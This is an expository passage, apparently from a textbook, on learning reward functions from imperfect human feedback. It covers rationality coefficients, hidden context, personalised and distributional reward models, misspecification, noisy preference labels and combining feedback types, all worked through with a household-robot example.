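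Ten frowns in one day are weaker evidence of dislike than one frown. If she dislikes what the robot is doing, the probability of ten frowns in a row is 0.8 × 0.6¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.0263. If she likes it, the probability is 0.0215, nearly all of which comes from headache days. The updated probability that she dislikes it is only 0.55, because ten frowns in a row are mostly evidence of a headache.

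This calculation requires the robot to know that headaches exist and how common they are, but most reward models receive only the options and the choices. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the model. It can be a rater's identity, the criterion a rater was told to use, or a momentary lapse.

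### Comparisons become votes

Suppose a company trains one reward model for all its robots by asking owners to choose between route A, over the rug, and route B, around it. 60% of owners prefer A by 1 unit of reward because it saves them a few seconds. The other 40% own valuable rugs and prefer B by 10 units. The average reward favours B by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units, but if everyone chooses the route they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices puts A ahead by log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41.

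Occasional mistakes by the owners would preserve some of the lost information. If every owner chose with β = 1, those who slightly prefer A would pick it 73% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B would almost always pick B. B would then win 56% of the comparisons. At β = 3, A would again win the majority, with 57%. The learned ranking can therefore depend on how careful the owners are, even when their preferences stay the same.

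Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard comparison learning ranks three or more options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can assign any reward to any option, and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

A third route, C, goes round the rug through the kitchen and takes longer than B. Owners who want speed rank the routes A, B, C, and owners with valuable rugs rank them B, C, A.

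| Route | Share preferring it to the other two routes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

Route B now comes first, although no owner's preferences have changed and 60% still prefer A to B. The company has only added a route that everyone considers worse than B. Here the result matches the average reward, but only by luck, because the table would be the same if the 40% preferred B by just a tenth of a unit.

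Owners can also manipulate the result. If everyone who wants speed claims to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way whenever a company pools their comparisons.

Hidden context doesn't always change the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparison learning gives the same order as average reward if the hidden variable adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option, and if small differences in reward still shift the odds. A tired rater's random slips might be noise of this kind, but a valuable rug isn't, because it lowers the reward of only one route.

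No method that sees only the comparisons can always recover the order of the average rewards, even with unlimited data. Least-squares regression on numerical ratings can, if people report their rewards accurately, because it converges to the average. But an owner with an heirloom can't give route A fewer than one star, however bad the route is for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that averaging gives the people with the most extreme preferences a lot of influence, which could be dangerous.

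### Detecting hidden context

The method that gives their paper its title, *distributional preference learning*, predicts a range of rewards for each option instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and trains on the probability

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, people choose A 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, they choose it 64% of the time. This spread represents disagreement in the data, so unlike ordinary uncertainty it needn't shrink as more data arrives.

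To measure hidden context in a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = variance of the means ÷ (variance of the means + average of σ²)

A low r² suggests that much of the variation in reward comes from something missing from the model's input. Researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters judged half the pairs of chatbot answers on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. A model trained only on the helpfulness half had an r² of 0.89, and one trained only on the harmlessness half had 0.77. When the researchers combined the halves without marking which was which, r² fell to 0.53. A second version of the method, which predicts probabilities for a fixed set of reward values, had an r² of 0.63 for helpfulness, 0.53 for harmlessness and 0.41 for the combined data. Its r² for harmlessness alone equals the first version's for the combined data, so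 a designer can compare r² between datasets but can't rely on one cut-off for every model.

A system can also use the spread to be more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The second version of their method did so 32% of the time when they used its average, but only 13% when they used the bottom 1% of its predicted range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. A large spread doesn't show whether people want different things or make more mistakes on that option, so it can't establish which of these the missing context should explain.

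### A reward for each user

A learner that knows which comparisons came from the same person can estimate what that person wants. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give each user a hidden vector z and make the reward depend on it:

P(A over B | z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A, z) − r(B, z))))

A neural network called an encoder takes several of a user's labelled pairs and outputs a distribution over z. Training rewards the system for predicting the user's choices and penalises it for moving that distribution far from a common prior. The method doesn't need the user's age, income or other personal details.

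For example, the company has two types of owner, those with a valuable rug and those who want speed. A new owner starts with a 0.40 probability of having a valuable rug. An owner with a valuable rug almost always chooses route B, while at β = 1 an owner who wants speed chooses it 27% of the time. One choice of B raises the probability of a valuable rug to 0.71, and a second raises it to 0.90. The robot can then use the reward that fits this owner instead of learning it from scratch.

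Poddar and colleagues also choose questions whose answers should reveal the most about z. In a simulated task, this achieved the same performance with half as many questions. A question that all users answer the same way reveals nothing about z, even if the answer is important.

Poddar and colleagues tested their reward models on language data with simulated users. In one dataset, two users agreed on the best and worst of four kinds of pet but disagreed about the middle two. On pairs where the users disagreed, their model, based on GPT-2, predicted the users' choices with 100% accuracy, compared with 71% for distributional preference learning and 63% for Bradley–Terry. In a second dataset, one user cared about helpfulness and the other about honesty. Their model's accuracy was 75%, and the other two methods each scored 50%. With four such users, their model's accuracy fell to 61%, and the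 other methods scored about 53%. The researchers had removed pairs on which all users agreed, which makes the task especially hard for a model with only one reward function.

Comparisons don't fix the scale of r, so the learned rewards for one user can be much larger than those for another. This made it harder to train one policy for everyone. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace the reward of an option with the average probability that the user prefers it to other options in the data, which is in effect a Borda count for a single user. This puts every user's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, which works well when the policy can behave differently for each person. But if two people have to share one behaviour, it again discards how much more one of them cares.

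The method uses context to represent differences in what people want. Poddar and colleagues say they are less concerned with inconsistent people than with people who reasonably want different things, and they assume that the answers used to infer z contain no noise. If a new owner who wants speed taps B by mistake, the robot will therefore start to treat her as someone with a valuable rug.

### A rationality coefficient for each rater

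Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give context the second job. They assume that everyone has the same reward function but follows it with different reliability. With x for what the system knows about the rater, the probability of choosing A is

P(A over B | x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(x) · (r(A) − r(B))))

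The paper writes β(x) as σ(x) and calls it a rationality scale. The reward is a weighted sum of features from a pretrained language model, and β(x) is a weighted sum of facts about the rater. One of those facts has a fixed weight of 1, because the choices alone can't determine the scales of β and the reward separately.

The reward weights and the rationality weights are not hard to fit when the other set is fixed, but fitting both at once can lead to a poor solution. The algorithm therefore takes a gradient step on the reward weights, then one on the rationality weights, and repeats. If it starts close enough to the true values and the data vary enough, the squared error due to limited data shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ n, where n is the number of comparisons. Liu, Lu and Sun also derive confidence intervals for the rewards and the rationality weights.

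The method was applied to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. The facts about raters included age, education, religion, ethnicity and familiarity with language models. Compared with the baseline groups, being 55 to 64 years old added 0.283 to β, and being somewhat familiar with language models added 0.203. Being unsure whether one had used a language model subtracted 0.079, and fluent English added only 0.009. All four effects were statistically significant.

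The researchers then had the system choose between answers by the lower end of each answer's confidence interval instead of by its estimated reward. With 128 candidates, a separate reward model gave the answers chosen this way an average score of 249.7, compared with 244.3 for those chosen by estimated reward. This supports being cautious about uncertain rewards, but it doesn't test whether β should vary between raters, because both methods used the same fitted model.

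A group's "rationality" coefficient, β, depends on how closely its wishes match the shared reward as well as on how carefully it chooses. Suppose most people in the data want speed, so the shared reward puts route A 1 unit above route B and they choose A 73% of the time. A group that chooses A only 27% of the time will get a β of −1, which Liu, Lu and Sun interpret as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. But its members may choose just as carefully and care more about their rugs than about speed. If a group is evenly split between the two wishes, its β is 0 and its choices no longer affect the reward. The higher coefficient for older raters could likewise mean that they answered more carefully or that their tastes were closer to the shared reward. The narrow confidence intervals don't distinguish between these explanations, because they are calculated on the assumption that everyone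 wants the same thing.

### Different wants or different error rates

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites psychological research showing that people with the same evidence can rationally reach different judgements because they define the problem differently, weigh the facts differently or have different ideas about how the evidence arose.

Removing a few bad raters won't leave only this kind of disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each rater's answers varied within a theme, compared with random answers. Most raters were more consistent than chance, but the degree of inconsistency varied continuously across raters, with no separate group of bad ones.

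Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show what a system would need to record to tell some of the explanations apart. Suppose an anonymous survey finds that half of all owners choose route A and half choose route B. At least three situations could produce this result:

| Situation | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with herself when asked again | People choose "no preference" if they can |
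|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks a side, but at random each time | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the app makes them choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The survey gives only the first column, which is the same in all three cases. Asking the same people again identifies the firm split. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

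lasting disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between people − disagreement within a person)

This is 0 in the first and third rows and 1 in the second. A "no preference" button then separates the first row from the third. These distinctions matter because the company should average out random answers, personalise if people firmly disagree, and ask a different question or abstain if nobody has a preference.

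In simulations with 512 anonymous answers per question, a rule based on those answers alone did little better than chance at choosing among the three responses. Adding up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with a "no preference" option made it reliable. The general guarantee requires far more data, about 9,000 repeated pairs in the simulated cases to be 95% sure of the right response to a single question. All the simulated people behaved exactly as the theory assumes.

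Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make random choices look like firm preferences. A rater who always presses the left-hand button would also look consistent unless the app swapped the options the second time.

Consistency also doesn't show that an answer reflects what someone wants. An owner who doesn't know that wheels damage her rug will choose route A every time, and the formula will count her mistake as part of the lasting disagreement. Asking her a third time wouldn't help, but the robot could tell her about the damage and then ask again.

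## Choosing the weights, and the cost of choosing them wrongly

Most of the examples give the owner a β of 1 or 3 to keep the arithmetic simple, but the designer of a real robot needs a way to choose the value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier researchers often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one hand-picked value for every kind of feedback. Neither approach works well for an owner who can easily pick the better of two videos but struggles with a steering handle.

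### Measuring β with a known reward

If the robot knew what the owner wanted, it could work out β from how reliably she chooses it. Ghosal and colleagues create this situation with a *calibration reward*. They tell a person how many points each outcome is worth, ask her to give feedback as if she wanted those points, and find the β that makes her responses most probable. The robot then uses that β to interpret feedback about a reward it doesn't know.

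Their test world is a 10 × 10 grid with tiles in four colours and a goal in one corner. A reward function gives each colour a value, and the learner spreads its belief over 1,000 candidates. Simulated people gave three kinds of feedback:

- *Demonstrations*, which the learner scores one action at a time. The agent sometimes slips, so nobody can choose a whole path in advance.
- *Comparisons* between two paths.
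- *Emergency stops*, in which the person sees the planned path and picks the moment to end it. The choice set contains every possible stopping time.

Ghosal and colleagues fitted β using four calibration rewards, with five pieces of feedback on each. The learner then received five pieces of feedback about the unknown reward. Ghosal and colleagues measured *regret*, which is 0 if the robot does as well as one that knows the true reward and 1 if it does no better than moving at random. When the simulated people chose badly, the learner with a fitted β had much lower regret than one that assumed β was 1, and about the same regret as one that knew the true β. The average error in the fitted β was between 0.05 and 0.06 for all three kinds of feedback.

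A short calibration can be much less precise than that. If the owner's true β is 1 and she answers 20 comparisons between options that differ in value by 1 unit, the β estimated from her score will typically fall between about 0.5 and 1.6. If she gets all 20 right, the best-fitting β is infinite, and the robot will treat everything she does next as a hard constraint. A designer can prevent this by putting a prior or an upper limit on β.

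### Why a low guess is safer

In these simulations, overestimating β raised regret, while underestimating it did little harm. Ghosal and colleagues explain the difference with three propositions.

One is that a higher β makes the learner more certain, because each choice leaves fewer reward functions plausible.

A learner that overestimates β can become nearly certain of a wrong reward function after a single mistake by the person giving feedback. If she picks an option that is worth L less to her than the best one, her true reward function gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β · L). For a loss of 1, this limit is 0.37 at β = 1, 0.05 at β = 3 and 0.00005 at β = 10.

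The earlier three-route example shows why later feedback may not repair the damage quickly. The owner's one fumbled drive over the rug (route A) favoured the wrong value, 1 second per metre, and her correct demonstrations of route D favoured the right value, 3 seconds per metre. The number of correct demonstrations needed to outweigh the mistake depends on β.

| Assumed β | Odds for the wrong value from the mistake | Odds for the right value from each correct demonstration | Correct demonstrations needed to outweigh the mistake |
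|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 1,690 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 14 |
| 5 | 244 million to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | 29 |

The evidence from the mistake can be arbitrarily strong, but a correct demonstration can favour the right value by at most 2 to 1, because an owner with the wrong value would be indifferent between A and D and would still show D half the time.

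The remaining proposition is meant to show that a low guess for β is safe even if the person turns out to be perfect. It says that if she always chooses optimally, her true reward function is among the best-fitting ones at any β. The proof compares candidates using only the numerator of the choice formula, which works only if they all have the same denominator. The two mirror-image hypotheses about the rug do, but candidates in general do not. Suppose an infallible owner demonstrates route D every time, and the robot considers every possible value for a metre of rug. At β = 0.5, the best-fitting value is about 2.5 seconds, which makes D the best route. At β = 0.1, it is 4.3 seconds, which makes route B better than D, since B beats D at any value above 4 seconds. More demonstrations of D would only make the robot more confident in the 4.3-second estimate.

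Guessing β too low also does harm, although the harm is usually slower and easier to notice. If a household robot assumes its owner's β is 1 when it is really 3, it needs three choices to become as confident as it should be after one, so it will ask more questions than necessary. A robot that assumes too high a β may instead stop asking when it is wrong. In the simulations, underestimating β also left the estimated reward values further from the true ones, even though the robot behaved about as well.

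### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The choice formula treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a learner that knew which bias a simulated person had with one that always assumed the Boltzmann model at β = 10. Assuming the wrong model did much more damage than the biases did. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a bigger one further away. A robot that assumes she can see both concludes that the distant reward is not much better than the near one.

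Ghosal and colleagues tested whether fitting β can make up for using the wrong model. They simulated demonstrations from people with three biases:

- *Myopia*, in which the person gives too little weight to later rewards.
- *Extremal bias*, in which she pays most attention to the most intense moment of an experience.
- *Optimism or pessimism*, in which she misjudges how likely good and bad outcomes are.

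Fitting β reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias, but not for optimism. For a person who was both myopic and extremal, average regret was 0.37 with β set to 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the true model of her biases. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Fitting also helped with myopic comparisons, but made little difference to myopic emergency stops.

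A fitted β limits the harm from misreading biased behaviour by making the robot less certain, but it doesn't correct the misreading. With optimism bias, the best-fitting β varied widely between reward functions, so a value fitted on the calibration rewards didn't work well for the unknown one. Under some strong biases, every candidate reward explained the behaviour about equally well, and the robot couldn't identify the true one with any value of β.

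The study with real people had only seven participants. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which the researchers showed them on screen. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard to give by running the game at six steps per second and having the agent keep sliding in its last direction if the participant pressed nothing. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested the learner on the fifth, which gave 35 trials. Fitting β significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the learner could also choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

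### Why choices alone don't reveal β

Calibrating β takes time, but the robot can't estimate β from ordinary feedback alone. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the choice probabilities the same, however much data the robot collects.

Two kinds of feedback about the same reward reveal the *ratio* of their coefficients. Suppose the owner picks route B over route A in 95% of comparisons on the app, but takes it in only 73% of her demonstrations because the controls are awkward. Then β times the difference in reward is about 3 for comparisons and about 1 for demonstrations, so her β for comparisons is about three times her β for demonstrations. The coefficients are 3 and 1 if the routes differ by 1 unit of reward, or 1.5 and 0.5 if they differ by 2.

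The ratio is enough to decide how much a comparison should count relative to a demonstration. It is reliable only if the same reward drives both, so an owner who takes a detour to teach the robot something would distort it. The absolute level also matters when the candidate rewards have fixed sizes, as hypotheses 1 and 2 do in the table.

A designer has to fix a scale to give β a definite meaning. Ghosal and colleagues fix the scale of the reward by treating the values of the four colours as a vector and giving every candidate vector the same length. Liu and colleagues use one formula for all raters to predict β from facts about each rater, and they fix one term in that formula instead.

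Calibration fixes the scale too, but it measures β per point of the calibration reward. If avoiding the rug matters to the owner only half as much as the robot's scale implies, she will be less reliable about the rug than she was about the points. The calibrated β will then be twice as high as it should be, and overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to get people to act on a reward that isn't their own. They suggest fitting β while averaging over the unknown rewards, but that still requires a prior over how large the rewards are likely to be.

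### Separating wants from errors

Multiplying both β and the reward by −1 also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. An owner who goes round the rug 95% of the time may value it and usually act on that preference, or may want it ruined and usually act against that preference. Designers rule out the second explanation by assuming that β is positive.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem goes far beyond the sign of β. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's wants into behaviour, including all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function there is some planner that connects them. Here are four explanations of an owner who always goes round the rug:

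| What she wants | How she turns it into behaviour |
|---|---|
| An undamaged rug | Sensibly, with some human weaknesses |
| A ruined rug | By always doing the opposite of what would help |
| Nothing | By following a fixed routine whatever the rewards |
| To make exactly the movements she makes | Perfectly, one step at a time |

Watching her in more rooms can't show which of the four explanations is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows what she would do in every situation, and all four still fit.

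Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the owner's behaviour, and the last two in the table contain almost nothing else, so they are close to the shortest possible. The second is the first with two minus signs added, so its length is about the same. The sensible explanation must also specify her biases and their strengths, which probably makes it longer than the last two. A preference for short programs would therefore favour explanations that nobody would accept.

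The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, supported by evidence that people's judgements of rationality are detailed and vary between cultures. The proofs about the other explanations assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning what people want is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. So they must share assumptions that don't come only from observation and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. One is that β is positive. Calibration relies on another, that someone who agrees to collect points is trying to collect them. If the owner then collects many points, the robot can rule out that she does the opposite of what she wants in that task, but it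 still has to assume that she pursues her own wishes in a similar way.

### How wrong the human model can be

Even with sensible assumptions, a model of human behaviour will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors a learner can tolerate if it has unlimited demonstrations. Their stricter standard of success requires the learned reward to rank every policy correctly, and their looser one requires only that it make the right policies optimal.

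A learner that assumes Boltzmann choices still meets the stricter standard when its value of β is wrong, but not when the model is wrong in any other way. It meets the looser standard for anyone who takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour fails even the looser standard if that assumption is wrong in any way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result about β.

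Ghosal and colleagues found that a wrong β can do serious harm, but Skalse and Abate let the learner choose rewards of any size, so it can compensate. If it assumes twice the true β, it halves all the rewards and keeps their order. The candidate rewards in the grid world are all the same size, so the learner there can't do this, and it has only five pieces of feedback to correct a bad start. Rescaling the reward also can't fix a wrong ratio between the coefficients for two kinds of feedback.

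Errors about the environment or the discount factor make all the standard models fail by both criteria. Suppose that driving over the rug saves the owner 1 unit of reward now and causes 2 units of damage ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the damage counts for only 0.7, so she drives over the rug. A robot that assumes a factor of 0.99 will conclude that the damage is at most about 1.1 units, instead of 2. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily.

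They use pass-or-fail standards, though, so a discount factor that is off by 0.0001 can fail even if the robot's behaviour would hardly change. They expect a small error to have a small effect, but leave the question open. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) replaces the pass-or-fail test with a distance between reward functions, and gives exact conditions under which the learned reward stays within a chosen distance of the true one.

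Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also measure the size of the error. They first prove that an almost perfect model of a person can still lead to a huge error in the estimated reward. For example, suppose the owner steers the robot exactly 41.273 centimetres from the rug, and people who don't care about rugs have an odd liking for that exact distance but otherwise behave as the model predicts. The model is wrong only about a tiny range of distances, but the one demonstration falls inside it, so the robot misses its strongest clue that the owner doesn't care about the rug.

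Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since it requires an error at precisely the observed action. They rule it out with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as one of the reward weights rises, it mustn't become more likely again as that weight rises further. In that case,

average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between the person and the model

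The divergence measures how much the person's action probabilities differ from the model's in the situations she actually meets. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of her actions changes with the reward weights. If it hardly changes, c is small and the guarantee is weak. Improving the model lowers the guaranteed limit in proportion to the drop in divergence, whatever caused the model's error.

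The limit can be too loose to use as a safety margin. Hong and colleagues give a formula for the largest possible divergence when the model assumes the wrong discount factor. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.8 for the person and 0.9 for the model, the formula gives 40. By comparison, a model that expects random choices among four actions has a divergence of 1.4 from a person who always takes the same one.

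In simulations, however, small differences between the person and the model led to only small errors in the reward. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated how often they would slip, who undervalued later rewards, or who were still learning the task. They also collected runs of the game Lunar Lander from ten people, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these people, then gave the learner a series of models that blended near-optimal play with the imitation. The closer the blend was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred the landing pad's position. This test was fairly easy because every blend was wrong in the same direction and the reward had only one unknown number. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that violates their condition, and they warn that relying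 on the guarantee in such a case could lead to very bad estimates without any sign of trouble.

### Lowering confidence during learning

A robot can also revise β as it works. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the example of a person who pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table. The robot's candidate rewards don't include distance from the table, so none of them explains the push. An ordinary learner still picks whichever candidate fits least badly. Theirs keeps a joint probability for the reward and β:

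P(reward, β | push) ∝ P(push | reward, β) · P(reward, β)

If the push is improbable under every candidate reward, a low β explains it best, so the robot's confidence in its own interpretation falls.

Suppose the household robot can also reach the desk through the hall. This route is worth 0 under both hypotheses, and the robot initially gives equal probability to β = 0 and β = 3. One evening the owner steers it through the hall. Under either hypothesis, she would do this with probability 0.05 if β = 3 and 1/3 if β = 0. The probability that β is 3 falls from 0.50 to 0.12, and the probability that the rug matters stays at 0.50.

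The next day she steers the robot round the rug. A robot with β fixed at 3 would raise the probability that the rug matters to 0.95, the same as it would have without the trip through the hall. The robot that has lost confidence raises it only to 0.57, but would have raised it to 0.77 without that trip.

The robot can't tell from the low β what is missing. The owner may have been avoiding a sleeping cat, in which case the robot needs a new feature in its reward function, or she may just have been steering carelessly, in which case it needs more data. Bobu and colleagues point out that the method can also fail in the opposite way, when a person wants something that isn't on the list but one of the candidates happens to explain her behaviour fairly well. This is more likely with a long and flexible list. They expect a robot to need many varied examples before it can tell that no single candidate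 explains them all.

The method was tested on a robot arm with seven joints, using both demonstrations and physical corrections. The tasks involved planning movements with only a few possible features, so the results don't show how well the method would work for a reward model with millions of parameters.

### Wrong labels in language-model data

Engineers who train language models on comparisons usually describe unreliable feedback with a *noise rate*, η, instead of β. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) assumes a noise rate below one half, caused by influences such as cognitive errors and social biases. If each label has a probability η of being reversed, then

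P(label favours B) = (1 − η) · P(B) + η · (1 − P(B))

Under this model, people make as many mistakes on important questions as on trivial ones. The noise rate is also hard to identify from the choices alone. If 73% of labels favour B, the raters may slightly prefer B and make no labelling errors, or they may all strongly prefer B and mislabel 27% of the pairs.

Much of this work modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. (DPO has its own β, which controls how far the model may move from its starting point and isn't a rationality coefficient.) *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) reviews several versions. One, cDPO, smooths the labels, so at a noise rate of 10% it treats a label for B as 90% for B and 10% for A. Another, rDPO, subtracts the effect that wrong labels would have on average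 and rescales the rest. The table shows how strongly one label for B pushes the model towards B when η is 0.1.

| Model's current probability for B | Ordinary DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.14 |

Ordinary DPO keeps pushing the model towards certainty that each label is right. This matters because most pairs in such datasets have only one label, so no second rater can correct a mistake. cDPO stops raising the model's confidence in a label at 90%, and lowers it if it goes higher. rDPO makes a larger update than ordinary DPO on every label, but over many labels the extra amounts from right and wrong ones cancel out, so the average update is the same as clean data would have given.

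None of these three methods looks for wrong labels. In the first row, the model gives the label a 99% chance of being wrong, and that label gets the strongest push. ROPO, another method in the review, gives uncertain examples less weight and filters out examples that look mislabelled. PerpCorrect detects wrong labels by comparing the model's perplexity (how poorly it predicts the text) on the two answers, then corrects them. The 2026 paper itself proposes learning a weight for each example. An inner loop trains the language model on the weighted examples, and an outer loop adjusts the weights according to a separate objective.

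Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, treat the preference probability as uncertain. Their method, DPO-PRO, penalizes the model for being very confident about a pair when the evidence of a preference is weak. Earlier methods of this type also guarded against changes in the prompts and answers, which often made them too cautious and computationally intensive. Kim and colleagues report that DPO-PRO was consistently more robust to noisy preferences than existing versions of DPO on standard benchmarks and a public health task.

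A method that filters or down-weights surprising labels can also remove accurate ones. If most owners in a dataset want speed, labels from the few who want the robot to go around an heirloom will look like mistakes.

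## Learning from several kinds of feedback at once

An owner who steers the robot, answers the app's questions and sometimes presses the stop button gives it three kinds of evidence about one reward function. A designer who has chosen a sensible weight for each kind still has to decide how to combine the three kinds, and the combination may be no better than the best kind alone.

### Three designs

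The simplest design trains a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and averages their outputs, but the outputs have no common scale. Suppose a model trained on the owner's comparisons, with an assumed β of 1, scores route B (round the rug) 3 units above route A (over it). A model trained on her ratings scores A 1 unit above B, so the average puts B ahead by 1 unit. If the designer had assumed a β of 6, the same comparisons would have given a difference of only 0.5, and the average would put A ahead by 0.25. Rescaling every model's outputs to the same spread stops the choice of β from changing the result, but then a model trained on five answers counts as much as one trained on five thousand.

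Another design trains a single reward model on everything and minimises a weighted sum of the losses:

total loss = w₁ × demonstration loss + w₂ × comparison loss + w₃ × rating loss

The designer picks the weights by hand, sometimes without realising it. If there are one demonstration and 25 comparisons, and each training step uses one of each, the demonstration is used 25 times as often as any single comparison, which has the same effect as giving it 25 times the weight. According to Baur and colleagues, a robotics method that Mehta and Losey published in 2024 sets the influence of each feedback type through design choices such as sampling rates.

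Joint inference gives each type of feedback its own likelihood and combines them to infer one shared reward function, as in the product formula. The likelihoods determine how much each signal counts, so the designer doesn't need separate loss weights. But β is part of the likelihood, so someone still has to set or estimate it.

### Averaging six types

Metz and colleagues tested the averaging design on six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. In six of the ten environments, a simulated body has to run, hop, walk or swim. The others are one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. Most datasets contained 10,000 stretches of behaviour, each up to 50 steps long. To simulate descriptions, a program sorted the recorded states and actions into 10,000 clusters and gave each cluster its average true reward.

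When each feedback type was used alone, the two descriptive types generally worked best, although demonstrations did better on Swimmer. On Swimmer and Ant, agents trained on learned rewards did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions did well partly because the feedback was simulated. A simulated description gives the exact average reward of a small region, while a rating has only ten possible values and covers up to 50 steps. No person could supply 10,000 such exact averages, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions would be hard to collect.

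Metz and colleagues also added noise to the rewards behind the feedback, at levels from 0.1 to 3. They call this level β too, but here a *higher* β means less reliable feedback. At level 1, the noise's standard deviation equals the full range of rewards, before the program cuts off values outside that range. Descriptions withstood noise better than ratings and comparisons did. Moderate noise sometimes even improved the trained agent, especially with corrections. They suggest that the noise mostly affected pairs of nearly equal quality, which made the model rely more on clearer differences.

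The correlation between a learned reward and the true reward predicted the agent's performance poorly. On Humanoid, some agents came close to expert level with learned rewards that correlated only weakly with the true reward. Giving the most weight to the most accurate reward model may therefore not produce the best behaviour.

The average of all six reward models matched the best single feedback type on HalfCheetah but did no better than a typical single type on Walker2d. In preliminary trials on HalfCheetah, every pair that excluded corrections, the weakest type there, beat both of its members. Because a plain average gives a bad reward model as much weight as a good one, Metz and colleagues also tried weighting each model by the inverse of its uncertainty, measured by how much the predictions of several versions of the model differed. They suspect that this measure was poorly calibrated.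 It also can't detect systematic errors, because versions trained on the same misleading labels will tend to make similar predictions.

### One estimate with four likelihoods

Baur and colleagues' algorithm, MAVRL, uses joint inference to learn from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. It uses the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons and the ordered-logit model for ratings. For demonstrations, it applies the exponential choice formula to each action, using the action's long-run value as its score.

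For stops, they model how a person's patience runs out. Let Δₜ be the long-run value that the robot loses at step t by not taking the best action. If the person hasn't yet stopped the robot, the probability that she does so at step τ is

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ · (Δ_τ + ρ · Δ_τ₋₁ + ρ² · Δ_τ₋₂ + …))

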